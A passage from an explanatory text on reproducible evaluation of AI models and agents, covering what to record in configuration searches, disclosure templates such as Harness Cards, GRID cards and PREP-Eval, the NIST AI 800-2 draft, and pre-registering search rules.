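| Seeds | For drawing configurations, tasks and worked examples, and for sampling the model's text |
| Every configuration tried | Including those that crashed, lost in an early round or came from an informal test by hand |
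| Stopping rule | The planned rule, and the date and reason if the search ended differently |
| Task splits | The identifier of every task in each set, and every occasion on which anyone scored the held-out tasks |
| Model versions | The exact name, provider and dates of use, and for open models a hash of the weights and the numerical precision |
| Code versions | The scaffold, tools, grader, evaluation package and software libraries |
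| Full logs | Every request and response, every tool result, and the extracted answer and score for each trial |
| Proposing model | The version, instructions and full output of any model that suggested or screened candidates |

When recording a search, people are most likely to leave out the configurations they dropped, but readers need these to judge how much of the top score is due to luck.

*SafetyRepro* also shows why code versions matter. Li and colleagues fixed eight bugs after a review of their code, then reran the grid. The worst bug had cut off the end of any prompt longer than 2,048 tokens, where the test question was. Average scores changed by less than 2 points at each number of worked examples, but one cell moved by 50.6 points. The researchers could measure these changes because they had kept the old results.

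Publishing the full record is sometimes unwise, because public logs can leak held-out tasks into the training data of later models, and logs of dangerous-capability tests may contain harmful instructions. An evaluator can instead give the full record to an auditor and publish a hash of it, which lets the auditor confirm later that nobody has altered the files.

### Disclosure templates compared

Several groups have proposed standard forms for this information. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* proposes a "Harness Card" with seven headings: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability, verification and governance. The card would show, for example, which tools the agent had and when the scaffold retried a failed step. The headings cover the scaffold but not the search that found it. The paper concedes that disclosure alone may not stop people from picking a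 scaffold that favours their model.

The paper also calls for testing at least two models in two scaffolds. In its supporting experiment, three models each attempted 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice in each of three scaffolds. The variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models, and the order of two models reversed between scaffolds in six of nine comparisons. But the models chosen were close together on a leaderboard, and the scaffolds ranged from minimal to full-featured, which favours a high ratio. If 13% of outcomes flip between runs, chance would produce about nine-tenths of the measured variance between models, and three equal models would show four or five reversals on average. A two-by-two grid therefore needs enough repeats to distinguish real reversals from noise.

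The "GRID card" from *SafetyRepro* lists the settings and the score, the range of scores over a named set of other configurations, the stability of any ranking, and what the evaluator did not vary. This is closer to what a reader of a search needs. Li and colleagues admit that an evaluator can still game the card by choosing which other configurations to include.

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, covers the whole evaluation process in six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis, and conclusions. At the end of the third phase, the evaluator *pre-registers* the plan by depositing it in a public or private time-stamped repository before collecting data. In the last phase, she publishes or files a final report that explains every departure from the plan. Of the three proposals, this one does the most to expose selective reporting, because a reader can compare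 the report with the earlier plan. It still needs a separate form, such as a Harness Card, for the technical details. Carro and colleagues demonstrate the protocol on five existing studies and one hypothetical one, so they have not yet shown that it improves a new evaluation.

NIST's AI 800-2 covers automated benchmark tests of language models and agents, with sections on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as a voluntary document in initial public draft, released on 30 January 2026 and open for comment until 31 March. NIST's questions to readers included which of the draft's practices were established and which were still emerging. An evaluator who cites it should name the draft and check for a later version.

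### Fixing the rule instead of the configurations

Pre-registration seems to conflict with adaptive search, since the evaluator can't list in advance the configurations that a search will choose. But she can register the rule that chooses them. For the running example, the plan could be:

1. Set aside 40 of the 100 tasks at random, with a stated seed.
2. Draw 60 configurations by the declared sampling rule and test each on 20 of the other tasks.
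3. Fit a named version of a surrogate model and test the configuration with the highest expected improvement. Repeat until the search has used 5,400 trials.
4. Choose the configuration with the highest predicted score.
5. Run it 15 times on each of the 40 held-out tasks and report the result, whatever it is.

Under this plan, the search can try any configuration in the declared space, and an auditor can replay the search from the logs. If a language model proposes the configurations, nobody can predict its suggestions, but the evaluator can still register the model's version and instructions, the number of proposals, and the rule for choosing among them, then save all of the model's output.

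The plan also needs a rule for faults, because something usually goes wrong. In Starace's GAIA experiment, for example, a provider's error code broke some of the runs. She might state which errors justify a rerun and promise to apply the same repair to every configuration. If she discovers a problem that the plan does not cover, she can file a dated amendment, which PREP-Eval explicitly allows. An amendment does not bias the final result if it is made before anyone has scored the held-out tasks and does not change those tasks. Once those tasks have been scored, she should label the new analysis as exploratory or test on new tasks.

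Registering a plan cannot make up for a poor measure. In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues registered the prediction that steadily increasing difficulties would harm an agent more than constant ones of the same average severity. The agents had to collect trade records from a deliberately unreliable data service. The first experiment used a different scaffold and score from those in the plan and found no effect. The researchers disclosed this and ran the registered version, in which GPT-5 lost 1.1 points on a 100-point scale (p = 0.034). This counted as a confirmation because the registered rule required a significant result in only one frontier reasoning model.

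But the registered scorer mainly graded the format of the submission and the agent's own account of its work. When Zhang and colleagues compared the submitted records from the same episodes with the correct ones, the effect disappeared. The rule was also easier to meet by chance because the experiment included more than one reasoning model. Readers can tell that the first experiment departed from its plan only because the plan was registered. The comparison showing that the confirmation depended on the scorer also required the saved episodes.

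Registration also does not stop an evaluator from running a private pilot and then declaring a space that suits her model. Carro and colleagues suggest that public registration with outside feedback makes this harder, because reviewers may ask for changes to the plan. A stricter safeguard is to have another team declare a second space before seeing any results, and run the same registered search in both.
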